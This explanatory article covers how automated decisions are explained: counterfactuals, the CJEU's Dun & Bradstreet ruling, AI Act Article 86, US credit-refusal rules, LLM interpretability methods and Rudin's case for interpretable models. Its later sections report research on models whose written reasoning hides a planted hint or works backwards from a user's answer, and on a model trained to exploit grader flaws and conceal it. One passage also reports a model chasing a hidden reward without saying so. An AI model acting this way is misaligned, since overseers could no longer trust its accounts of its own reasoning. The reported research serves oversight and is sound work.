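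Such failures can occur in common types of model. The same paper shows a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, in which a counterfactual suggests working more hours and yet working slightly more than the suggested number brings the refusal back. The paper also cites a 2022 result that slightly altering a counterfactual can make it invalid, and the finding by Günther and colleagues that counterfactuals, like SHAP values, are uninformative about arbitrarily complex functions. A bank probably wouldn't choose a model that behaves so oddly, but an applicant can't tell from the counterfactual whether it has. (The explanation cards that the paper proposes would state how far the advice holds.)

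Even perfectly stable advice applies only to the current model. The refused applicant would score 80 without the missed payment, 5 points above the pass mark, so if the bank raised the mark to 85 before they reapplied, it would refuse them again. Replacing the model could be worse for them. Suppose the bank corrects its record because the missed payment was someone else's, and the applicant has meanwhile built up some savings. They would score 90 under the present model. Under the second model in the discussion of attribution, someone with neither problem scores only 70, so the bank would refuse them because both problems had been fixed rather than just one.

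The method has a more basic problem with images. Searching for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output is also how researchers produce adversarial examples, which are images with barely visible changes that make a network give a completely different label. A list of such changes would explain nothing to a patient whose scan a network had classified as abnormal. Wachter and colleagues attribute the problem to searches that end slightly outside the range of realistic images, and say that counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them.

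### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, and recitals are introductory text that is not binding. Article 15(1)(h) does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the researchers took this to mean a general overview of the system. They proposed counterfactuals as something firms could provide beyond what the law required.

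On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the same article differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

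The company had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been weighted equally. The score indicated that she had very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. She took the matter to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company was obliged to tell her.

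That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the company should disclose:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a band of ages

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers. She reasonably suspected that the company had told her something untrue, and with all this material she could have recalculated her own score. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether Article 15(1)(h) required the company to disclose this much, and what should happen if some of it was a trade secret.

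The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, read together with recital 71, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision and express a view on it, and the court reasoned that they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. It must also be concise and easy to understand, and a company must give one even when the calculation is complex.

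The Court did not adopt the expert's list as the required minimum. According to paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The fraud model's formula would be 250 trees, which would be useless to a customer with a blocked payment. But because the Court objected to complexity, the loan bank could probably send its model's formula, a table of four rows that anyone could read.

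In paragraph 62, the Court suggested an alternative very close to a counterfactual. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, considers this a good method in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* and refers its readers to Wachter and colleagues.

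A single counterfactual might still not satisfy the Court, which also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The shortest answer for the loan applicant doesn't mention savings. A safer letter would say that the model uses savings and missed payments, that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment, and that higher savings alone would not have changed the result. This letter is one sentence longer and covers every change the applicant could ask about. If the model used 87 features, the bank would again have to choose which changes to report.

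CK still could not recalculate her score from such an explanation. The Court dealt with her doubts about the company's honesty in other ways. She could use her general right of access to check the personal data behind the score and to obtain the profile the operator had received. If that profile differed from what the company had told her, the company would have to explain the difference.

The Court rejected both automatic refusal and automatic disclosure when a company claims a trade secret. The company must give any information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. This review covers only information the person would otherwise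 be entitled to. Article 15(1)(h) doesn't necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm, so Dun & Bradstreet might never have to show CK its formula, but it couldn't refuse to explain the decision merely by claiming a trade secret.

The CJEU interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. Those courts therefore can't treat the right to an explanation as optional, though each has to decide what makes an explanation intelligible in the case before it. CDBF expects the same interpretation to apply in principle to Swiss law, which has a similar provision.

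The right applies only to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer really weighs the score of 20 against other evidence before refusing, the right may not cover the applicant. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by treating the calculation of a score as an automated decision in itself when the lender draws strongly on it.

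### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. Article 86, which RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, covers decisions a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

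Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but leaves out those that detect financial fraud. The loan applicant could therefore rely on Article 86 even if a loan officer made the final decision, while a customer whose payment the fraud model blocked could not. The applicant would learn how much the officer relied on the score, which they couldn't learn from a counterfactual about the model alone. A writer for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, doubts that Article 86 will have much practical effect, because the GDPR right overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

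It has become unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, and *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave the same date for Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows, and the new regulation doesn't amend it.

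On a literal reading, then, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data protection. One could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and that Article 86 therefore covers nothing yet.

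If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules apply, the amended Act covers its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline. If the bank put its loan model into service in 2025 and never significantly changed its design, applicants might never be able to use Article 86. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR, if the decision was automated enough to qualify.

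### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants in the United States to a statement of the specific reasons. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, has long advised that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It has also allowed lenders to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, so the statement is something like a feature attribution without the numbers.

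The commentary allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons in more than one way. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. This works well for a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns its own points. The loan model's features interact, so the bank would first need something like SHAP to divide the score among them.

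As before, the result depends on the comparison group. If the comparison group is all applicants, SHAP counts both low savings and the missed payment against the applicant, so the letter would list both as reasons. The only applicants just above the pass mark are those with low savings and no missed payment, who score 80. Compared with them, SHAP assigns 0 to low savings and −60 to the missed payment, so the letter would list only the missed payment. The second letter matches the counterfactual, but neither letter has to include the fact that better savings would not have been enough.

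In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CJEU later similarly rejected complexity as an excuse. The Bureau can withdraw its circular, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, which only Congress can repeal.

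## Explaining the outputs of large language models

Feature attributions and counterfactuals suit a model that takes a fixed list of features and returns one score. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose the loan bank stops using its four-row table and instead gives each applicant's letter, bank statements and credit report to a language model, which writes a recommendation to approve or refuse. The bank again refuses the applicant with low savings and a missed payment, and the applicant wants to know why.

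The bank could treat every token as a feature and score it by the effect of removing it, which is how *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines input attribution. A file of 2,000 tokens and a recommendation of 300 would give 600,000 scores for the effect of each token in the file on each token in the recommendation. Another 44,850 would cover the effects of earlier tokens in the recommendation on later ones. The bank could score only the effects on the word "refuse" at the end, but the model writes several paragraphs about the applicant before that word, and the highest scores may fall on those paragraphs instead of on the file.

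Removing a word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "I have never missed a payment" loses "never". If the letter and the credit report both mention the applicant's missed payment, removing either mention alone may not change the output, so both could score zero.

The problem gets worse with agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or running code. Each action changes what the model reads next. If an agent opens the wrong person's credit report at step 3 and recommends refusing the application at step 12, the highest-scoring words at step 12 may all come from the wrong report. The scores would be accurate, but the applicant needs to know that the agent opened the wrong report.

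*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, criticizes methods such as LIME and SHAP more generally, arguing that they are superficial and don't reconstruct the algorithm a model runs. For a deeper explanation of a language model, researchers can study the numbers inside it or the reasoning it writes down.

### Splitting internal activity into parts

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. A single number rarely has a single meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron.

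For example, a model whose activations have only two numbers could represent three concepts by giving savings the direction (1, 0), debts (−0.5, 0.87) and refusals (−0.5, −0.87). The first number would then respond to all three concepts, so nobody could interpret it by itself. The encoding works as long as the model needs only one or two of the concepts at a time. If all three are equally present, they cancel out to (0, 0).

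A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover the concepts. It rewrites each activation h as a sum:

h ≈ b + a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, each a is the strength of that direction in this activation, and b is a constant. There are usually far more directions than numbers in the activation. Training pushes the sum close to h, measured by squared error, while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, which is the "sparse" part. In the toy case, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions and describe an activation of (2, 0) as "savings, strength 2". With a real model, nobody knows the concepts beforehand. A person or another language model has to read the texts in which a direction is strongest and think of a label. (Researchers call these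 directions "features" too. "Components" is less confusing, because they are inside the model and not part of its input.)

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active components shows what a model represents at one point, but not how it got from the question to the answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps in between. Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024.

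The researchers built a replacement model by training 30 million components, closely related to those in a sparse autoencoder, to replace the original model's neurons. They kept the attention layers, which move information from one token to another, as they were when the original model ran. Wherever the replacement's numbers differed from the original's, they added the difference back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They could then calculate, for one prompt, how much each active component contributed to later components and to the output. Finally, they removed the minor contributions and manually grouped components with similar labels.

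One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, components for Dallas activated components for Texas, which combined with others for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". This suggests that the model didn't rely only on having memorised a similar sentence, though a direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active.

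The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas components, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" components, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Then they replaced the Texas components with California components taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Scores for the words in the prompt could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

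The researchers say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the attention layers are frozen, the graphs can't show why the model drew on one part of a text and not another. For a loan file, that could be the main question. An applicant might accept that the missed payment led to the refusal and still want to know why ten years of regular payments didn't outweigh it.

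Medical prompts gave both clear and unclear results. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Its graph ran through components for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. For a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, it suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

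### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detectors had not been trained on. A linear probe is a very simple detector that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes did better and needed little compute, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

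*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. The paper doesn't rule out other uses.

One possible reason is that the autoencoders often find the wrong parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from known components. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true components, although the sums of the parts they found accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well and still find the wrong parts. In the toy case, the directions right, left, up and down can rebuild every pair of numbers perfectly, yet only "right"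 matches one of the three concepts.

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples of the thing to be detected. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, has no examples to label. A sparse autoencoder can at least give the auditor a list of candidates to investigate. The recent evidence is mixed even for this use, as an auditing contest described below shows.

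The two best-known industry teams have since changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic, where adding a simple vector to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them, then made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, mainly because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. Neither team has given up on internal explanations, but a refused applicant is unlikely to get a complete one soon.

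### Reading activations as words

Much of the strongest work of 2026 translates activations directly into language without first splitting them into parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, traces this idea to the logit lens. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a choice of next token, and the logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely.

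For each word in a model's vocabulary, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. A researcher can then list the words whose patterns are active. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with 8. The lens shows "spider" partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, they replaced the France pattern with the China pattern in four questions, and Claude's answers for the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to China's.

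These swaps are good evidence that the patterns help produce the answers, but the patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Heavily practised skills can evidently bypass the patterns the lens reads. If the bank's model automatically marked down applicants who wrote in a certain dialect, in the same way that Claude continued the Spanish, the lens might show nothing.

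Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which they measure as:

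FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The pairs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions can score well on this measure without being true, or even readable. The researchers therefore checked whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour in the expected way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which they changed to a mouse. They then rebuilt the activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's activity. The model now tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though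 the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

The method can also help explain an agent's actions. In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later drew on that result. An attribution graph supported this. Components for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the tool's answer. Attribution graphs, the older method, are therefore still useful for testing hypotheses from the newer one.

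Anthropic also ran the auditing contest mentioned above. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the automatic grader used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to find the cause of the model's strange habits, such as recommending chocolate in every recipe. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they found components for single habits but not for the idea connecting them. However, both tools in this contest were trained only on generic text. In earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model.

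Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, one description included a specific historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor can use these patterns to judge which claims to trust. But with a loan file, a description could misreport one missed payment as a default on a car loan, and an applicant who received it would have no way to tell.

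More fundamentally, the translator is itself a large language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never used, and nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which claim. It is also slow, writing about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Testing the model's written reasoning

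The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the model writes itself. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer, and any model will give reasons afterwards if asked. These explanations are easy to read but may not be faithful. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Its attribution graph showed instead that one path had estimated the sum to be near 92, another had worked out that it ended in 5, and the two had combined to give 95. The model had learned to describe addition separately from learning to do it.

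Most researchers can't see inside the model, so they use a test with planted hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to B, allowing for some that would have changed by chance. The hint must have influenced the rest.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

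In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, while others presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access to a system. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek's did so in 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites the study for a range of 1–20%, which is closer to the rates for many individual hints than to the averages.

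The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young, which tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The way a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. The paper also cites other research in which a standard training method lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without hurting accuracy. That method rewards a model only for correct answers, so it does nothing to keep the model's stated reasoning in line with what it computes.

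Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments each time. A loan officer could test for this by asking whether applicant A is riskier than applicant B, and then whether B is riskier than A. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives plausible reasons, those reasons can't both explain its judgement. Models trained to reason at length did better on the paper's tests but still failed some.

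The hint test can also be too generous because it counts a mention of the hint as a success even if the reasoning misdescribes how much the hint mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is how easily a reader can spot a problem from the reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor.

In some cases, access to a model's internals can settle whether its written reasoning matches its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared three chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku with graphs of the model's internal computation. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it taking the square root of 64, as its written reasoning stated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, its reasoning described using a calculator it didn't have, and the graph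 showed no sign of a real calculation. In the third case, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8, although its written steps ran forwards and looked normal.

Written reasoning still has some value as an explanation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a test in which researchers corrupted single steps of a chain of thought and measured the effect on the answer. Corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer only about 70–85% of the way through the chain, so the earlier steps did influence it. The last steps may contribute little.

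Reasoning is becoming less visible in the newest commercial models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More of a model's reasoning can therefore go unwritten, though these comparisons don't show that the reasoning it does write is false.

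Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in a text translation of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and fed the change back into the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. The effect was fragile, though, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

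### What the bank could tell the applicant

The bank could most easily write its letter by copying the model's reasoning, but this could mislead the applicant. Suppose the reasoning is that a missed payment and low savings make repayment unlikely, but the file also contains a note from a branch manager who dislikes the applicant. The bank could remove the note and run the model again. If the recommendation changes to approval and the note was not in the original reasoning, the letter would have left out a factor that affected the recommendation. Until someone has run tests like this, the model's account is only a hypothesis about the decision. Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a plausible hypothesis may not meet that requirement.

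The internal methods can supply better evidence, but mostly to the provider. A bank that uses a language model over the internet normally can't see its activations. If the provider found that a pattern for "missed payment" was active, and that replacing it changed the recommendation, it would have established part of the mechanism. That finding would be valuable to an auditor but incomplete as a letter to the applicant, because the file could also have influenced the model in ways the method can't detect. A description from a natural language autoencoder would be another hypothesis unless it was tested in a similar way.

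The bank can get a more dependable reason by changing the file and rerunning the model. It could run the model 100 times on the original and 100 times on a copy without the missed payment, since a language model's answers can vary from run to run. If refusals dropped from 97 to 4, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment was decisive. This is a counterfactual explanation with the limits described earlier, and it doesn't show how the model works. But anyone with the file and access to the same model could check it.

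Developers could also build language models that are easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes changing every stage of training so that a model's output divides into contributions from separate concepts. Banks don't have to wait for such models if they use a language model only to read the file and answer two questions: whether savings are low and whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. The old four-row table could then determine the decision. The letter could state the exact rule, and the applicant could point out any fact that the model had misread. *Lie to Me* describes a similar approach that translates structured reasoning problems into symbols, but notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended problems. The table can't account for, for instance, whether an applicant had a good excuse for missing the payment.

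## Disclosing which features a model uses

If the four-row table decides the loan, the bank could print it on the back of every refusal letter. It could also publish much less. The possibilities fall into roughly four levels, each adding to the one above it:

| What the bank publishes | In the loan case | What the refused applicant can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of data | "Your financial history" | Almost nothing |
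| The list of features | Savings and missed payments | Which records to check for mistakes |
| The overall ranking | Missed payments first, savings second | Which feature matters more on average |
| The complete rule | Four scores and a pass mark of 75 | Their own score, and every change that would have led to approval |

The ranking comes from averaging. A missed payment takes off 20 or 60 points, depending on savings, so 40 on average. Low savings take off 10 or 50, an average of 30. The second loan model from the discussion of attribution has the same ranking, with averages of 30 and 20, and uses the same features and category of data. But it refuses people with neither problem, whom the first model approves. An applicant who knew everything except the complete rule couldn't tell which of the two models the bank was using.

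With the complete rule, an applicant can work out what the decision would have been with any different data. They can also see that savings never change a decision at this pass mark, because people who have always paid on time score 80 or 90 and pass, while people who have missed a payment score 20 or 70 and fail. They could not have learned that from the SHAP scores or from a counterfactual about their own case.

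With 100 yes/no features, the table would need 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far too many to write out. But if each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, the complete rule is only 100 numbers, a starting score and a pass mark. Letting every pair of features interact adds 4,950 more numbers. The loan model has this form. An applicant starts with 90 points and loses 10 for low savings, 20 for a missed payment, and another 40 for having both. Whether the complete rule can also serve as an explanation therefore depends on the form the developer chose as well as the number of features.

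### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build inherently interpretable models whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the complex model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

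She also argues that a judge or loan officer often knows something that isn't in the data, but can't tell how much to adjust a score for it without knowing what the score already includes. She adds that models with many inputs are prone to clerical errors. If a form has 130 entries and staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Simple models can still come from machine learning. For one family of them, the program looks for the rule f that minimises:

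(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of conditions in f)

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program will add a condition only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule can be very hard because there are so many possible rules, but Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS that eliminates most of them without checking each one.

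Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. She points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

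### How much accuracy they give up

Her claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or age. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested it on twenty such datasets in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They compared seven common machine learning models with seven additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

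Results are more mixed in a larger benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates, with extensive tuning for each model. It includes one modern interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a curve for each feature and, optionally, tables for pairs of features. The results below cover three credit datasets and two others.

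| Dataset | Measure | Linear or logistic regression | EBM | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC (higher is better) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Home equity loans | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card defaults | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| House prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.199 |
| Aerofoil noise | Error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 |

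AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. On credit data, the EBM's AUC was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than that of complex models. On aerofoil noise, the best complex model's error was 44% lower than the EBM's, although those data are also a table of meaningful measurements. Across all 51 datasets, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's on average. Even the top-ranked model fell short of the best method by 6.4% on average, because no model was best on every dataset.

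Complex models have improved since then. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that beats every model outside its own family on the same benchmark by more than 200 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning on roughly three datasets in four. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so a bank would still have to check whether the gain on its own data was 0.002 or 0.02.

The bank would also have to try several interpretable methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as predicting whether someone will repay. Methods that search for very short rules took much longer to train, but a bank that makes thousands of loans can easily accept the extra time. Readability may be a bigger problem. An EBM with 100 curves is far easier for an analyst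 to check than 250 trees, but it is still too long for a refusal letter.

The case for interpretable models is much weaker for images and language. *Transparent AI* (2025) notes that the accuracy gap may be larger for very high-dimensional data, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says simple models often do relatively badly on complex tasks. A rule about one pixel or one letter means nothing by itself, so there is no short list of features to start from. Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define for images, but says developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a model reason from similar past cases.

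No one can follow the whole calculation of any of the most capable language models. Developers who release a model's weights have published its complete rule, but that rule is billions of numbers long, so even this full disclosure doesn't explain the model's decisions.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

COMPAS is a tool that US courts and prison services use to estimate the risk that someone will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. In Wisconsin, the state accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to using a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The judge mentioned these ratings when ruling out probation, and gave him six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

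Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't check how COMPAS had arrived at his scores. According to Justice Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including that the police had arrested him 12 times before. He also had Northpointe's guide, which explained that the scores rest largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as drug use and criminal associates. He didn't know how much weight COMPAS gave each factor. An expert witness said that the court didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

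If the police had actually arrested Loomis 11 times, he could have corrected the answer, but he couldn't have found out whether the correction would lower his score. The parties also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. The state said that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor.

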